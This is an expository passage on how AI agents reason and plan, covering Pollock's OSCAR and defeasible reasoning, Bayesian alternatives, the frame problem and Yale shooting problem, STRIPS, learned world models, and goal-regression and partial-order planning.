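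A Bayesian gives each lottery ticket a 0.999999 probability of losing and doesn't have to decide whether to believe that it will lose. But a conclusion that follows logically from several uncertain premises can be less probable than any of them. Pollock thinks this is a serious fault in the Bayesian approach, because people constantly draw conclusions from several beliefs at once without calculating whether they can still trust the result.

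Fitelson replies that the loss has a limit. If a claim's uncertainty is 1 minus its probability, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is never greater than the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If two premises are each 99% probable, the conclusion is at least 98% probable. In the lottery, a million premises each have an uncertainty of one in a million. These add up to 1, so the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability is 0, which is correct because "no ticket will win" is certainly false. An agent can therefore rely on short arguments from nearly certain premises, but in long arguments it has to track how much uncertainty has accumulated.

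### Why the reasoning never finishes

Pollock argues that an agent can't, in general, make sure that a conclusion has no defeaters before relying on it. He thinks a generally intelligent agent needs at least *first-order logic*, the standard logic of statements about "all" and "some". According to Church's theorem, no procedure can always determine whether a statement in this logic follows from given premises. So no procedure can always determine whether the agent's information supports a defeater, and an agent that waited to find out might wait for ever. OSCAR therefore works out which of its arguments stand so far, and repeats the calculation as it constructs more.

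Beliefs can therefore change without new evidence. Suppose the robot believes that the box is in A because the stock list says so. It also knows that the list dates from Monday and that the pharmacy rearranges its cupboards every Tuesday. When it puts these facts together on Wednesday, it gains a reason to distrust the list without observing anything new. Pollock calls such reasoning *doubly defeasible*, because either more information or more thought can overturn a conclusion.

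Pollock calls a conclusion *justified* if it stands given the arguments that the agent has constructed so far, and *warranted* if it would stand given every argument that the agent could ever construct from the same information. The agent has to act on its justified conclusions, but it is trying to find the warranted ones. He credits Raymond Reiter and David Israel with observing in 1980 that, in a logic as rich as first-order logic, the warranted conclusions are generally not *recursively enumerable*. This means that no computer program, even one that runs forever, can list all the warranted conclusions and nothing else.

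A deductive reasoning program can list every provable conclusion by going through all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. It never has to remove a conclusion, because a valid proof stays valid whatever else the program finds. A defeasible reasoner may list a conclusion and later find a defeater for it, so it must be able to remove conclusions from its list.

Pollock showed that if an agent can retract its conclusions and its patterns of inference are "well behaved", it can reason so that its verdict on each conclusion eventually becomes correct and stays correct. He compares this to a wobbling soap bubble that gradually settles into shape. However, the agent generally can't tell when a verdict has settled.

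This theorem doesn't apply to a simple robot with a fixed, finite set of possible arguments, which could check them all and stop. But Pollock concludes that an agent with richer reasoning never completely finishes a problem. It can put the problem aside, but it has to remember how it reached its answer in case it later finds a mistake.

Bayes' rule describes how beliefs change with new evidence better than it describes how they change with more thought. Its usual form assumes that the agent already gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Pollock objected that real agents often have no good reason to be certain of a necessary truth. Fitelson answers with Garber's 1983 proposal, in which the agent assigns probabilities to sentences in a simple language, and "A entails B" can be one of its basic sentences. The agent can then be unsure whether A entails B and learn the answer like any other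 fact. Fitelson concedes that this agent must still be certain of every *tautology* (a sentence true by its form alone) in the simple language, and real people sometimes aren't. The proposal also doesn't give the agent a way to search for a proof, as OSCAR's reasoner does.

### Three hundred propositions

Pollock also argues that no real agent could have all the probabilities that full Bayesianism requires. The separate probabilities of two propositions don't generally determine the probability that both are true. If P has probability 0.7 and Q has probability 0.6, the probability of both can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. To settle every question about n yes-or-no propositions, the agent generally needs a probability for each of the 2ⁿ ways in which they could be true or false together. For 300 propositions that is about 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than the estimated 10⁸⁰ to 10⁸⁵ elementary particles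 in the universe. Pollock (2007), in *Probable Probabilities*, credits the philosopher Gilbert Harman with this observation and adds that 300 propositions are far too few to describe many real problems.

The arithmetic is correct and rules out an agent that stores a separate number for every combination, but an agent could still calculate the numbers as it needs them. For example, someone who thinks that 300 coins are fair and don't affect one another has a probability for each of the 2³⁰⁰ possible results, and can calculate any of them from the single number 0.5.

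*Bayesian networks*, which Pollock credits to Judea Pearl's 1988 work, extend this idea to propositions that do affect one another. A network is a diagram in which arrows point to each proposition from the few that directly influence it. The agent stores a proposition's probability only for each combination of truth values of those direct influences. If none of the 300 propositions has more than three direct influences, the agent needs at most 300 × 2³ = 2,400 numbers.

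Pollock replies with a puzzle. A table holds 300 numbered blocks, and a panel has a button for each. Pushing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove that block. If the arm succeeds, the player earns $100. Half of the blocks are greasy. The arm always removes a block that isn't greasy, but removes a greasy one only 10% of the time. The player has 300 chances to push a button, and can pay $1 between pushes to see which blocks are left. Most people quickly find the best plan, which is to push every button once and never look. A first push succeeds 55% of the time, so it gains $53 on average. A block still on the table after a push must be greasy, so pushing its button again gains only $8 on average.

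Pollock found that most AI planners of the time could not even represent this puzzle. He argues that a Bayesian network would not help, because each set of blocks that might be on the table has its own probability that pushing a given button will work. There are 2³⁰⁰ such sets, and none of these probabilities follows from the others.

But these probabilities are separate only if the other blocks might make a difference. Pollock writes that a few general probabilities "completely describe the problem". If so, whether a block is on the table after a push depends only on whether it was there before, whether the player pushed its button and whether it is greasy. That takes eight numbers, plus one for the chance that a block is greasy, and the same nine apply to every block and every push. The puzzle therefore doesn't show that a network must be impossibly large. Pollock can still reasonably ask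 what entitles the agent to assume that the blocks don't affect one another.

Even when a network is small enough to store, an exact answer can take far too long to calculate if many things influence one another, so agents often approximate. One way is *sampling*. The robot could keep 1,000 guesses about where the box is, 600 for A and 400 for B. After reading "A", it gives each guess of A a weight of 0.8 and each guess of B a weight of 0.2, then draws 1,000 new guesses in proportion to the weights. About 857 of them will be for A. Two cupboards don't require this method, but it works the same way when each guess describes an entire hospital. Sampling can miss unlikely possibilities. If none of the 1,000 guesses puts the box in the laundry, reweighting them can never make the laundry look likely.

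Arcieri and colleagues say that neither exact calculation nor sampling scales well to complex environments, so they train neural networks to update the belief state instead. One network predicts how the belief state changes after an action, and another corrects the prediction after an observation. A third predicts what the agent would observe in a given state. The networks learn from records of actions and observations, so nobody has to know the true states or specify the probabilities. One of the test problems is based on monitoring data from a real railway. The method only approximates Bayes' rule, and its accuracy depends on the training.

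The 2³⁰⁰ argument is therefore strong against an agent that keeps a complete table, but weak against probabilistic agents in general. Engineers avoid the table by assuming that most things don't directly affect one another, by sampling, or by training a network to estimate what they can't calculate. Any of these methods can fail, and an agent that discovers the failure has to revise its beliefs for a reason its original model didn't include. Pollock's account describes this kind of revision well.

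### Combining two tests

Pollock thinks agents can fill many gaps in their probabilities by defeasible reasoning. In his main example, 60% of people with Bernard's symptoms have a certain disease. The figure rises to 80% for those who test positive on one test and 75% for those who test positive on another. Bernard tests positive on both. The rules of probability alone allow his chance of having the disease to be anything from 0 to 1.

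Pollock's *Y-principle* says what the agent should expect unless it knows something more. If r and s are the probabilities after each test alone, and a is the *base rate* (the probability before either test), the probability after both is

Y(r, s : a) = rs(1 − a) / (a(1 − r − s) + rs).

For Bernard this is 0.24/0.27, or 0.889. One of Pollock's papers on OSCAR gives 0.923, which is the answer for a base rate of 0.5. His 2007 paper gives the correct figure.

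The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds are 1.5 to 1 before either test, 4 to 1 after the first test alone, and 3 to 1 after the second alone. The Y-principle multiplies the odds from the two tests and divides by the base odds. That gives 4 × 3 / 1.5 = 8, or a probability of 8/9. Without the division, the base rate would count twice, because both test figures already include it.

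Leaving out the base rate can make a second positive test result lower the probability of disease instead of raising it. Suppose 10% of people have a disease, and a positive result on either of two tests raises the probability to 40%. After two positive results, the formula gives 80%. With a base rate of 50%, it gives only 31%, which is lower than the probability after one positive result. Pollock points out that using 50% in every case is equivalent to *Dempster's rule*, a well-known method for combining evidence.

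In *Joint Probabilities*, Pollock applies the same reasoning to two imperfect sensors for the same event. If the hospital robot had two separate scanners and both read "A", each reading alone would raise the robot's credence from 0.6 to 0.857, and the Y-principle would combine them into 0.96. This matches the earlier result from Bayes' rule for two independent readings, because the formula follows from the ordinary rules of probability if the tests are independent both among people who have the disease and among people who don't. Pollock adds an argument that an agent may assume this independence when it has no information to the contrary.

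Pollock argues by counting possibilities. Suppose we pick 500 people at random from a group of 1,000, and then separately pick 500 at random from the same 1,000. The two selections will nearly always share about 250 people, as independence predicts, because the vast majority of possible pairs of selections overlap by about that much. Pollock proves more generally that as the population grows, the share of possible arrangements in which the Y-principle is almost exactly right approaches 100%.

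This is a reasonable default, but real tests are not a random selection from all possible arrangements. If two companies build their tests around the same protein, both tests will tend to be wrong about the same patients. In the extreme case, the second test repeats the first. If a positive result on either test alone gives a probability of 0.8 and the base rate is 0.6, the probability after two positive results is then still 0.8, but the Y-principle gives 0.914. Pollock's agent would withdraw the higher figure if it learned that the tests share a method, which would be an undercutting defeater, but until then it will be overconfident.

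## Predicting what an action will and will not change

The robot estimated whether the box had moved by assuming a 10% chance that a nurse would move it while the robot was fetching the key. Someone had to give the robot that number. To plan, the robot needs many more predictions like this one, mostly about the effects of its own actions.

Taking the key from its hook puts the key in the robot's gripper. The robot must also believe that the box is still in its cupboard and that the patient is still in the same bed. These beliefs do not follow logically from the robot having taken the key, though people hardly notice that they assume such things.

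### Three problems about consequences

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described what became known as the *frame problem*, the difficulty of inferring what an action leaves unchanged without a separate rule for every fact. Hanks and McDermott's *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* gives the example of a man named John who wakes up and then eats breakfast. Rules about what waking and eating change are not enough to prove that John is still awake after breakfast. A designer can add a rule, called a *frame axiom*, that eating breakfast leaves a person awake, but then needs others for whether he is dressed, what the weather is, and so on. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts, there are 100,000 action-fact pairs, most of which need a frame axiom. Pollock's *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World* reports that early programs used most of their resources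 to prove that things had not changed.

The survey *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) treats the frame problem as a question of how to write descriptions of actions. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it was also a problem about knowledge. He illustrated it with a story in which a robot's spare battery is on a wagon, in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers then build a robot that works out the consequences of its actions before it acts. The bomb goes off just after this robot proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls.

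The *qualification problem* is that nobody can list everything that could stop an action from working. Pollock can usually feed his cat by opening a can, putting the food in a bowl and putting the bowl in front of the cat. This fails if, for example, the cat is chasing a mouse, is in a coma or has been frightened by the dishwasher. McCarthy's 1977 example is a car that won't start because of a banana in its tailpipe.

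The *ramification problem* is that nobody can list all of an action's effects. Striking a match lights it, but also uses up the match, displaces some air, warms the atmosphere slightly and sends a little light into space. An agent can nearly always ignore such effects, but sometimes they matter. For example, feeding a cat makes it slightly heavier, which is important if the cat is balancing on a board that is about to give way.

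### STRIPS

Most planning programs have avoided these problems with some version of a format from STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. A STRIPS action has three parts. *Preconditions* must hold before the action, the *delete-list* contains what stops being true, and the *add-list* contains what becomes true. For the hospital robot, one action might look like this:

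| Part | Carry the box from A to the bedside |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | The robot is at A; A is open; the box is in A |
| Delete-list | The robot is at A; the box is in A |
| Add-list | The robot is at the bedside; the box is at the bedside |

To predict an action's result, the program removes the items on the delete-list from its description of the world and adds those on the add-list. It leaves everything else unchanged, so it doesn't have to work out that cupboard A is still open or that the patient is still in bed. The philosopher John Haugeland called this the "sleeping dog strategy".

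The strategy works because a person has already thought about what carrying a box changes. Suppose a nurse has taped the patient's chart to the box. The chart moves with the box, but the action's description does not mention charts, so the program will still have the chart listed in cupboard A. The program also cannot work out simple consequences. If the designer wrote "the box and the robot are at the bedside" as a single entry, a basic STRIPS planner could not infer that the box is at the bedside. Each entry therefore has to be a *literal*, a simple statement or its negation.

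Pollock argues that designers often cannot know which preconditions and effects to include until they have solved the planning problem themselves, which would make the planner unnecessary. For example, nobody would think to list the cat's weight until they had thought about the board. This objection is too strong for closed settings. In a simulated warehouse with only trucks, hoists and crates, one set of action descriptions can cover thousands of different deliveries, and finding the plans is still hard. In a real hospital, though, the designer would have to anticipate every relevant detail, such as a taped-on chart.

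### Presuming that things stay the same

Pollock wanted the agent to do this reasoning itself. He started with *temporal projection*, the principle that if something was true earlier, the agent has a defeasible reason to believe it is still true. His example is a robot that has to press one of two buttons, depending on which of two meters reads higher. It can look at only one meter at a time, so while it reads the second, it has to presume that the first has not changed.

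The presumption weakens as time passes. In the code that Pollock gives for OSCAR, its strength after Δt steps is

2ρ^Δt − 1,

where ρ is the probability that the fact lasts through one step. If the steps are independent, the fact lasts through all of them with probability ρ^Δt. Pollock measures the strength of a reason from 0, for an even chance, to 1, for certainty, so the formula doubles this probability and subtracts 1. He sets ρ, somewhat arbitrarily, at 0.999. The strength is then about 0.98 after 10 steps and 0.81 after 100. It reaches zero near step 693, when the fact is as likely as not to have changed.

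*Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World* gives a different formula, (2ρ − 1)^Δt, which falls to about 0.25 by step 693 and never reaches zero. It suits facts that are as likely to change back as they were to change, such as whether a lamp is on. However long an agent has been away, the lamp is at least 50% likely to be in the state the agent last saw. The formula in the code suits facts that stay false once they stop being true.

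The weakening lets an agent notice change. Suppose an object looks red to OSCAR at step 1 and blue at step 30, with no tinted glasses distorting its view, and OSCAR has to decide what colour the object is at step 50. The presumption that it is still red has a strength of 0.904, and the presumption that it is still blue has a strength of 0.960, so OSCAR concludes that the object has changed colour and is now blue. If the two presumptions were equally strong, they would defeat each other and OSCAR would have no opinion.

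Pollock argues that an agent could not learn from scratch that things tend to persist. To find out whether an object has kept its colour, the agent must look at the same object twice, and it recognises objects largely by their visible properties. If these all changed at random, it could not tell which object was which. Even a camera that watched one object without a break could follow it only by assuming that its position changes gradually. The agent therefore needs a built-in presumption of stability. It can refine this presumption later, for example by learning that wet paint does not stay wet for long, and the learned probability then replaces the default.

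The presumption cannot apply to every statement. Suppose the robot sees the box in cupboard A at nine o'clock. It follows that the box is in A *or* the ward is on fire. At ten the robot sees that the box has gone. If the "or" statement had persisted since nine, the robot would have to conclude that the ward is on fire. Pollock therefore limits projection to "temporally projectible" statements, but admits he has no theory of which statements qualify. OSCAR projects basic statements, some of their negations, and combinations of these with "and". Pollock adds that every theory of this kind has the same gap, and that other researchers had overlooked it.

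### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott showed in 1986 that a presumption of persistence does not by itself solve the frame problem. In their *Yale shooting problem*, a man is alive and a gun is loaded. After a wait, someone fires the gun at him, and being shot with a loaded gun kills. Anyone would conclude that he dies. But there are two ways to tell the story with only one unexpected change:

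- The gun stays loaded during the wait, and the man stops being alive when he is shot.
- The gun somehow stops being loaded during the wait, and the man survives.

In the logics that Hanks and McDermott examined, a conclusion follows only if it is true in every version of events with as little change as possible, so these logics can't establish whether the man dies.

Comparing the strengths of the presumptions does not solve the problem either. Suppose someone last checked that the gun was loaded at step 1, saw the man alive at step 29 and fired at step 30. The presumption that the gun is still loaded at step 30 has a strength of about 0.94, and the presumption that the man is still alive at step 50 has a strength of about 0.96. An argument is no stronger than its weakest part, and the argument that the man dies depends on the gun being loaded. The agent would therefore expect him to survive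 just because someone had checked on him more recently than on the gun.

Pollock's solution is a *causal undercutter*, a special kind of undercutting defeater. If something happens that is enough to end a fact, the agent loses its reason to presume that the fact continues. In Pollock's version the victim is called Jones. He is alive and the gun is loaded at step 20, someone fires it at step 30, and a shot takes 10 steps to kill. OSCAR has to decide whether Jones is alive at step 50. Its reasoning, slightly simplified, is as follows:

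1. Jones was alive at step 20, so presumably he will be alive at step 50.
2. The gun was loaded at step 20, so presumably it is still loaded at step 30.
3. Firing a loaded gun at Jones is enough to kill him, so he will be dead at step 50.
4. The shot also undercuts the presumption in step 1, because it is enough to end Jones's life.

OSCAR has no information that anything unloaded the gun, so it has no similar defeater for the presumption in step 2 that the gun stayed loaded. This earlier presumption takes precedence over the later one that Jones stayed alive, so OSCAR concludes that Jones is dead.

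Yoav Shoham and others had already suggested the simpler rule of applying all such presumptions in order of time, so that changes happen as late as possible. Henry Kautz found a counterexample. Suppose a car's owner knows that someone stole it from a car park on either Monday or Tuesday. An owner who follows the simpler rule first presumes that the car was still there on Monday, and so concludes that the theft happened on Tuesday, which is absurd. Pollock's undercutter doesn't lead to this conclusion, because it applies only when a known cause forces a change, and nothing here forced the theft to happen on one day rather than the other.

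Pollock calls this the first fully general solution to the frame problem to be implemented. It handles Hanks and McDermott's case, but he had to add another defeater for a version in which doctors revive Jones after the shooting. Without it, the law that the shot kills Jones would still support the conclusion that he is dead. The solution also requires causal laws, which the agent must learn or get from its designer.

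These laws can be incomplete. Pollock's agent can learn that striking a dry match usually lights it, and treat this as a law whose other conditions are unknown but normally hold. It predicts that a car will start without first checking for a banana in the tailpipe. It will sometimes be wrong, but it can withdraw the prediction if it finds the banana. This is a reasonable answer to the qualification problem if a plan only has to be likely to work.

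Pollock addresses the ramification problem by having OSCAR work out an effect only when it has an interest in that effect. It would not think about Alpha Centauri unless a question about Alpha Centauri came up. This avoids useless reasoning, but the agent still has to ask the right questions. Pollock admits that even physicists find this hard. Once they know that two billiard balls will collide, they can easily calculate what happens next, but with 100 balls on the table they may not notice that a collision is coming, because there are 4,950 pairs to consider.

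### Complete lists and probabilities

Raymond Reiter's *successor-state axioms* solve the frame problem without defeasible reasoning. Each axiom gives all the conditions under which a fact is true after an action. For example, a gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action loaded it, or it was already loaded and the action neither unloaded nor fired it. Waiting does neither, so the gun in the Yale shooting problem stays loaded during the wait, and the man dies when it is fired. A thousand facts need a thousand axioms, instead of one for nearly every pair of a fact and an action.

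The words "if and only if" require the designer to guarantee that the list is complete. If a child takes out the bullets and the axiom does not cover that case, the program will still prove that the gun is loaded. Pollock objects that nobody can write true axioms of this kind for the real world, because every action has endless effects. Even an axiom that listed only the known effects would be too long to use. OSCAR's laws can be incomplete, but its conclusions are then only provisional.

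A causal probabilistic model, such as a Bayesian network with a copy of each fact for each moment, needs no special rule for the Yale shooting problem. Suppose the gun stays loaded through each step of waiting with probability 0.999, and a shot from a loaded gun kills with probability 0.95. After ten steps the gun is 99% likely to be loaded, so the man dies with probability 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%. The gun may still have become unloaded, but the probability of that is only 1%. If the man is found alive after the shot, it rises to about 17%. The model also handles the stolen car correctly, because if theft was equally likely on each of the two days, it remains so once the car is found to be missing.

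The designer of such a model still has to choose which facts to include, which ones directly affect which others, and how strongly, or choose data from which a program can estimate these things. Leaving out an arrow from "wait" to "loaded" has the same effect as a frame axiom, and the model will be wrong if the arrow belongs there. A network needs relatively few probabilities, so finding the right arrows is harder than finding the probabilities.

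### Learning the consequences from data

A program can also use records of earlier actions and their results to learn a *world model*, a representation that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. This removes the need to write frame axioms by hand. The predictions then depend on what the records contain and on what information the model receives when it predicts.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained language models on more than 10 million records of programs using computers, including command lines, web browsers and phone apps. The models predict what the computer will return, given the history so far and the next action. In one example, a program runs a script that processes a table of data, and the model predicts that the computer will run out of memory. Nobody had to list "enough memory" as a precondition of running that script. The team reports that its models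 predict such results significantly better than the leading general-purpose models it compared them with.

Its designers still supply many of the details. Their instructions for simulating a command line describe the computer's initial state and give rules for how that state changes and for tracking side effects. To simulate a nearly full disk, the designers also specify that a software package will download normally but fail to unpack, and that the partly downloaded file will remain. They do this to control the simulation, but it is the same work as writing a STRIPS action.

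Ordinary language models learn about actions less directly. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) points out that their basic training teaches them how text continues, not what happens after an action. In tests for *ActionReasoningBench* (2024), GPT-4o answered none of the questions about indirect effects correctly, and o1-preview scored 18.4%. Both models are long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

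*ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) improved language models' results by making them update a full description of the world after each action. GPT-4o's score rose from 74% to 95% on questions about the state of a simulated depot, but fell from 80% to 53% on a task about moving around a grid. The models' mistakes were closely related to the frame, qualification and ramification problems. The method relied on a handwritten description of each action's preconditions and effects, so a person had again done part of the reasoning.

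Keeping track of unchanged facts may be easier for language models than it was for logical programs. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy did not fall when a problem involved more objects or people, though some models did worse after longer series of changes.

Records can also leave out important changes. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which may produce no informative message. A model that learns only from what appears on the screen may have nothing to learn from until a later action needs the file. Even a well-trained model needs the right facts about the present situation. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) notes that a real environment may be too large to describe in one prompt, so a fixed selection can leave out facts that affect the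 result while including many that do not. The person or program making the selection must decide which facts are relevant, as Dennett's robots had to.

A prediction can look right and still break a basic rule about what persists. In an example from *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a model generates a smooth video of a falling cup that passes through a solid table. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) explains that learned models get worse with actions and situations that are unfamiliar from their training data, and that each wrong prediction is then used to make the next. If a model were right 99% of the time at each step and its errors were independent, it would complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 61% of the time. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) warns that the errors need not be independent, because a wrong prediction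 can influence what the agent does next.

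## Deriving subgoals by reasoning backwards from a goal

If the hospital robot can predict what its actions will do, it can look for ones that would help it deliver the box. Usually no single action is enough, so the robot has to find other things to achieve first. Aristotle's agent did this when it reasoned back from the coat to what the coat required. Computer programs have done it since 1957, when Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the first version of the General Problem Solver, or GPS.

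### Means-ends analysis

Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, explains that the program grew out of an earlier one for proving theorems in logic. He and his colleagues used it to study problem-solving in general and also how people solve problems. Its method, *means-ends analysis*, has four steps:

1. Compare the present state with the goal and find a difference.
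2. Choose an operator (an action) that reduces that kind of difference.
3. If the operator's preconditions don't hold yet, make them the next subgoal and go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise apply the operator, and compare the result with the goal again.

In one of Newell's examples, GPS has to turn the formula "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The two halves are in the wrong order, and swapping them gives "(if not P then Q) and R". The left half now has an "if" where the goal has an "or", and a rule of logic lets the program replace "if not P then Q" with "P or Q". Swapping P and Q removes the last difference.

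The core of GPS contains nothing about logic. For each type of problem, a programmer writes a separate part that detects differences and a table that links each difference to the relevant operators, so the programmer has already done some of the thinking. One such part was for the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. This puzzle is awkward for means-ends analysis. Someone has to bring the boat back after each crossing, but halfway through the solution two people have to return together, which increases the difference from the goal more than sending one person back would.

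### Goal regression

*Goal regression* doesn't need a table of differences. It uses statements about what an action would achieve in given circumstances. Pollock, in *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents*, calls them *planning-conditionals* and writes them (A/C) ➤ G, which means that doing A when C is true will achieve G. To find a plan for G, an agent does the following:

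1. If G is already true, the plan has no steps.
2. Otherwise, find a planning-conditional that ends in G, and make its condition C a subgoal.
3. When there is a plan for C, add the action A to the end of it.
4. If a subgoal has several parts, plan for each part separately and merge the plans.

Suppose the hospital robot knows that the box is in cupboard A. Its gripper can hold only one thing at a time. We ignore its movements between rooms.

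| Goal | Action that achieves it | What must be true first |
|---|---|---|
| Box at the bedside | Carry it there | Box in the gripper |
| Box in the gripper | Lift it out | A open, box in A, gripper empty |
| A open | Unlock A | Key in the gripper |
| Key in the gripper | Take it from its hook | Gripper empty |

The gripper is empty at the start, so the robot can stop reasoning backwards. Reading the actions from the bottom up gives a plan: take the key, unlock A, lift the box out and carry it to the bedside. Every row of the table is correct, but the plan fails because the robot is still holding the key when it tries to lift the box.

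In this example, only one action achieves each goal. Usually there are several, and the agent has to search through them. *Planning with Certainty*, a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines regression planning as a search from one subgoal to another, instead of from one state of the world to another.

Pollock prints the full record of OSCAR's reasoning on a smaller problem. An agent in a library wants to know the time. It knows that reading the clock will tell it the time if it is at the clock, and that going to the clock will get it there if it is at the library. The reasoning first goes backwards:

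- OSCAR wants a plan for knowing the time, so it looks for a plan for being at the clock.
- To find that, it looks for a plan for being at the library.
- To find that, it asks whether the agent is at the library already, and it is.

OSCAR then builds three plans, working forward from the agent's starting point. The first has no steps and leaves the agent at the library, the second is to go to the clock, and the third adds reading it. OSCAR records each result as a conclusion, such as "plan 3 is a plan for knowing the time", just as it records that an object is red.

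### When subgoals interfere

In Pollock's harder version, Horatio is at the library and wants to know the time and Beethoven's birthday. He can learn the birthday by asking the librarian. OSCAR finds a plan for each goal. But going to the clock takes Horatio away from the librarian, so OSCAR adds the requirement that he ask his question first, which lets him achieve both goals.

Sometimes neither order works. The standard example is the *Sussman anomaly*, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, who discussed it in the 1970s. Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on A. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The agent can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

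Suppose the agent starts with the goal of having A on B. It moves C to the table and puts A on B. To put B on C, it must take A off again, which undoes the first goal. It then has to put A back, for five moves in all. If it starts with the goal of having B on C, it puts B on C straight away, which buries A under two blocks. It has to take that stack apart to put A on B, then take A off again to put B on C, and then put A back, for seven moves in all.

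The best plan has three moves:

1. Move C to the table.
2. Put B on C.
3. Put A on B.

The first and third moves are for getting A on B, and the second is for getting B on C. A planner can't find this plan if it finishes the shortest plan for one goal before starting on the other.

Richard Korf introduced the term *serialisable* in 1987 for a set of subgoals that an agent can achieve in some order without ever undoing an earlier one. Horatio's two goals are serialisable. In Rubik's Cube, the obvious subgoals of putting each piece in its place are not serialisable, because a player usually has to disturb correctly placed pieces to move the others. Choosing different subgoals can help. In the block problem, an agent that adds "C on the table" as its first subgoal can then put B on C and A on B without undoing anything. The agent can also achieve the original two goals in that order, but only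 if it moves C to the table before putting B on it, and the goal "B on C" alone gives it no reason to do so.

### Causal links and threats

Planners can find such interleaved plans if they record what each step is for. In 1991, David McAllester and David Rosenblitt introduced *causal links* to record this. A causal link records that one step makes a fact true and that a later step relies on it. For example, moving C to the table makes A clear, and A must be clear before it can be put on B. A step *threatens* a link if it could make the fact false between those two steps.

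A *partial-order planner* orders two steps only when it has a reason to. One reason is a threat, which the planner can often remove by adding an ordering. In Dyer's *CS 540 Lecture Notes*, the two ways to do this are *demotion*, which puts the threatening step before the link begins, and *promotion*, which puts it after the link ends. If neither fits with the order already chosen, the planner has to go back and change something else.

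In the Sussman anomaly, goal regression produces the three moves but doesn't order "put B on C" relative to the other two, because B and C are both clear at the start. Two threats then determine the order.

| Fact and the step that relies on it | Threatening step | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| C is clear, for moving C to the table | Put B on C | Put B on C after moving C |
| B is clear, for putting B on C | Put A on B | Put A on B after putting B on C |

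The planner can't demote either threatening step, because no step can come before the start. Promoting both gives the three-move plan without anyone having to decide which of the two goals comes first.

Reordering the steps can't repair the robot's plan. Lifting the box relies on the gripper being empty, as it is at the start, and taking the key threatens that condition. The robot can't take the key before the start or after lifting the box, because it needs the key to open the cupboard the box is in. So the planner must find another way to empty the gripper, such as putting the key down. This step threatens the link from taking the key to unlocking the cupboard, so the planner places it after the unlocking. The repaired plan has five steps: take the key, unlock the cupboard, put the key down, lift the box out, and carry it to the bedside.

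Some effects occur only under certain conditions, so another way to repair a plan is to make sure those conditions don't hold. Suppose a nurse needs the patient's chart to stay in the cupboard. Carrying the box away will move the chart only if the chart is taped to it, so the robot can peel off the tape first. Pollock credits this method, called *confrontation*, to J. Scott Penberthy and Daniel Weld, whose planner UCPOP appeared in 1992.

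UCPOP tries to resolve every threat, including those whose conditions would never come true. For example, even if nobody has taped the chart to the box, it may add an unnecessary rule about step order, which can cause trouble later in planning. OSCAR looks for threats that would occur in some permitted order of the steps. Pollock proves that a planner is *complete* if it uses goal regression, splits goals into parts, and repairs interference by ordering or confrontation. Such a planner will eventually find a plan if one exists and it has all the relevant planning-conditionals. The proof assumes that goals and conditions are simple statements or their negations, joined by "and".

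### How hard planning is

Finding a plan can take a very long time. Weld (1999) points out in *Recent Advances in AI Planning* that planning is a class of problems, which differ in the language used to describe the world, the goals and the actions. Propositional STRIPS is one of the simplest of these languages. A state is a finite list of facts, each true or false, and an action has fixed preconditions and effects. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that even in this language, deciding whether any plan exists is *PSPACE-complete*. This means that a program can solve the problem using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved this way. Researchers expect every algorithm for such a problem to take exponential time on some instances.

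A problem with a short description can require an enormous plan. Suppose an agent faces a row of 30 switches, all off. It can turn a switch on only if every switch to its right is on, and doing so turns those switches off. There are only 30 actions, but the switches work like a binary counter, so turning them all on takes 2³⁰ − 1 moves, which is more than a billion.

A program can check whether such a plan exists without writing it down. It tries each possible halfway state, checking whether the agent can get from the start to that state and from that state to the goal. It checks each half in the same way. After 30 halvings, every remaining stretch is at most one action long. The program stores only about 30 states at a time, but it may have to try an enormous number of combinations.

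The theorem is about the worst case, and many problems are much easier. An agent that doesn't need the shortest plan can solve any ordinary block-stacking problem by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. Bylander's result explains why no planner can be fast on every problem, but it doesn't show which method will be fastest on the problems people care about.

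### Forward search and landmarks

Backward search seems better than forward search because it considers only actions relevant to the goal. A robot in a hospital can do hundreds of things at any moment, and few of them would help it reach its goal. Suppose a planner has ten possible actions at each step when it searches forward from the present state, but three relevant ones when it searches backward from the goal. For a ten-step plan, it would have 10 billion sequences to consider searching forward and 59,049 searching backward.

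Forward search nevertheless overtook backward search around 2000, because researchers found good ways to estimate how far a state is from the goal. Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner's planner HSP and Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel's FF both calculate their estimates from an easier problem in which actions never make anything false. In this *relaxed* problem, achieving one subgoal can't undo another, and a program can quickly find a plan if there is one. FF uses the length of that plan as its estimate.

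At the start of the Sussman anomaly, the agent has three possible moves. Moving C to the table leaves a relaxed problem that takes two steps to solve, while putting B on C or C on B leaves one that takes three. A planner that follows this estimate therefore moves C to the table. The estimate is then lowest for putting B on C, and after that for putting A on B. The planner finds the best plan without backtracking, although it has no record of what any step is for.

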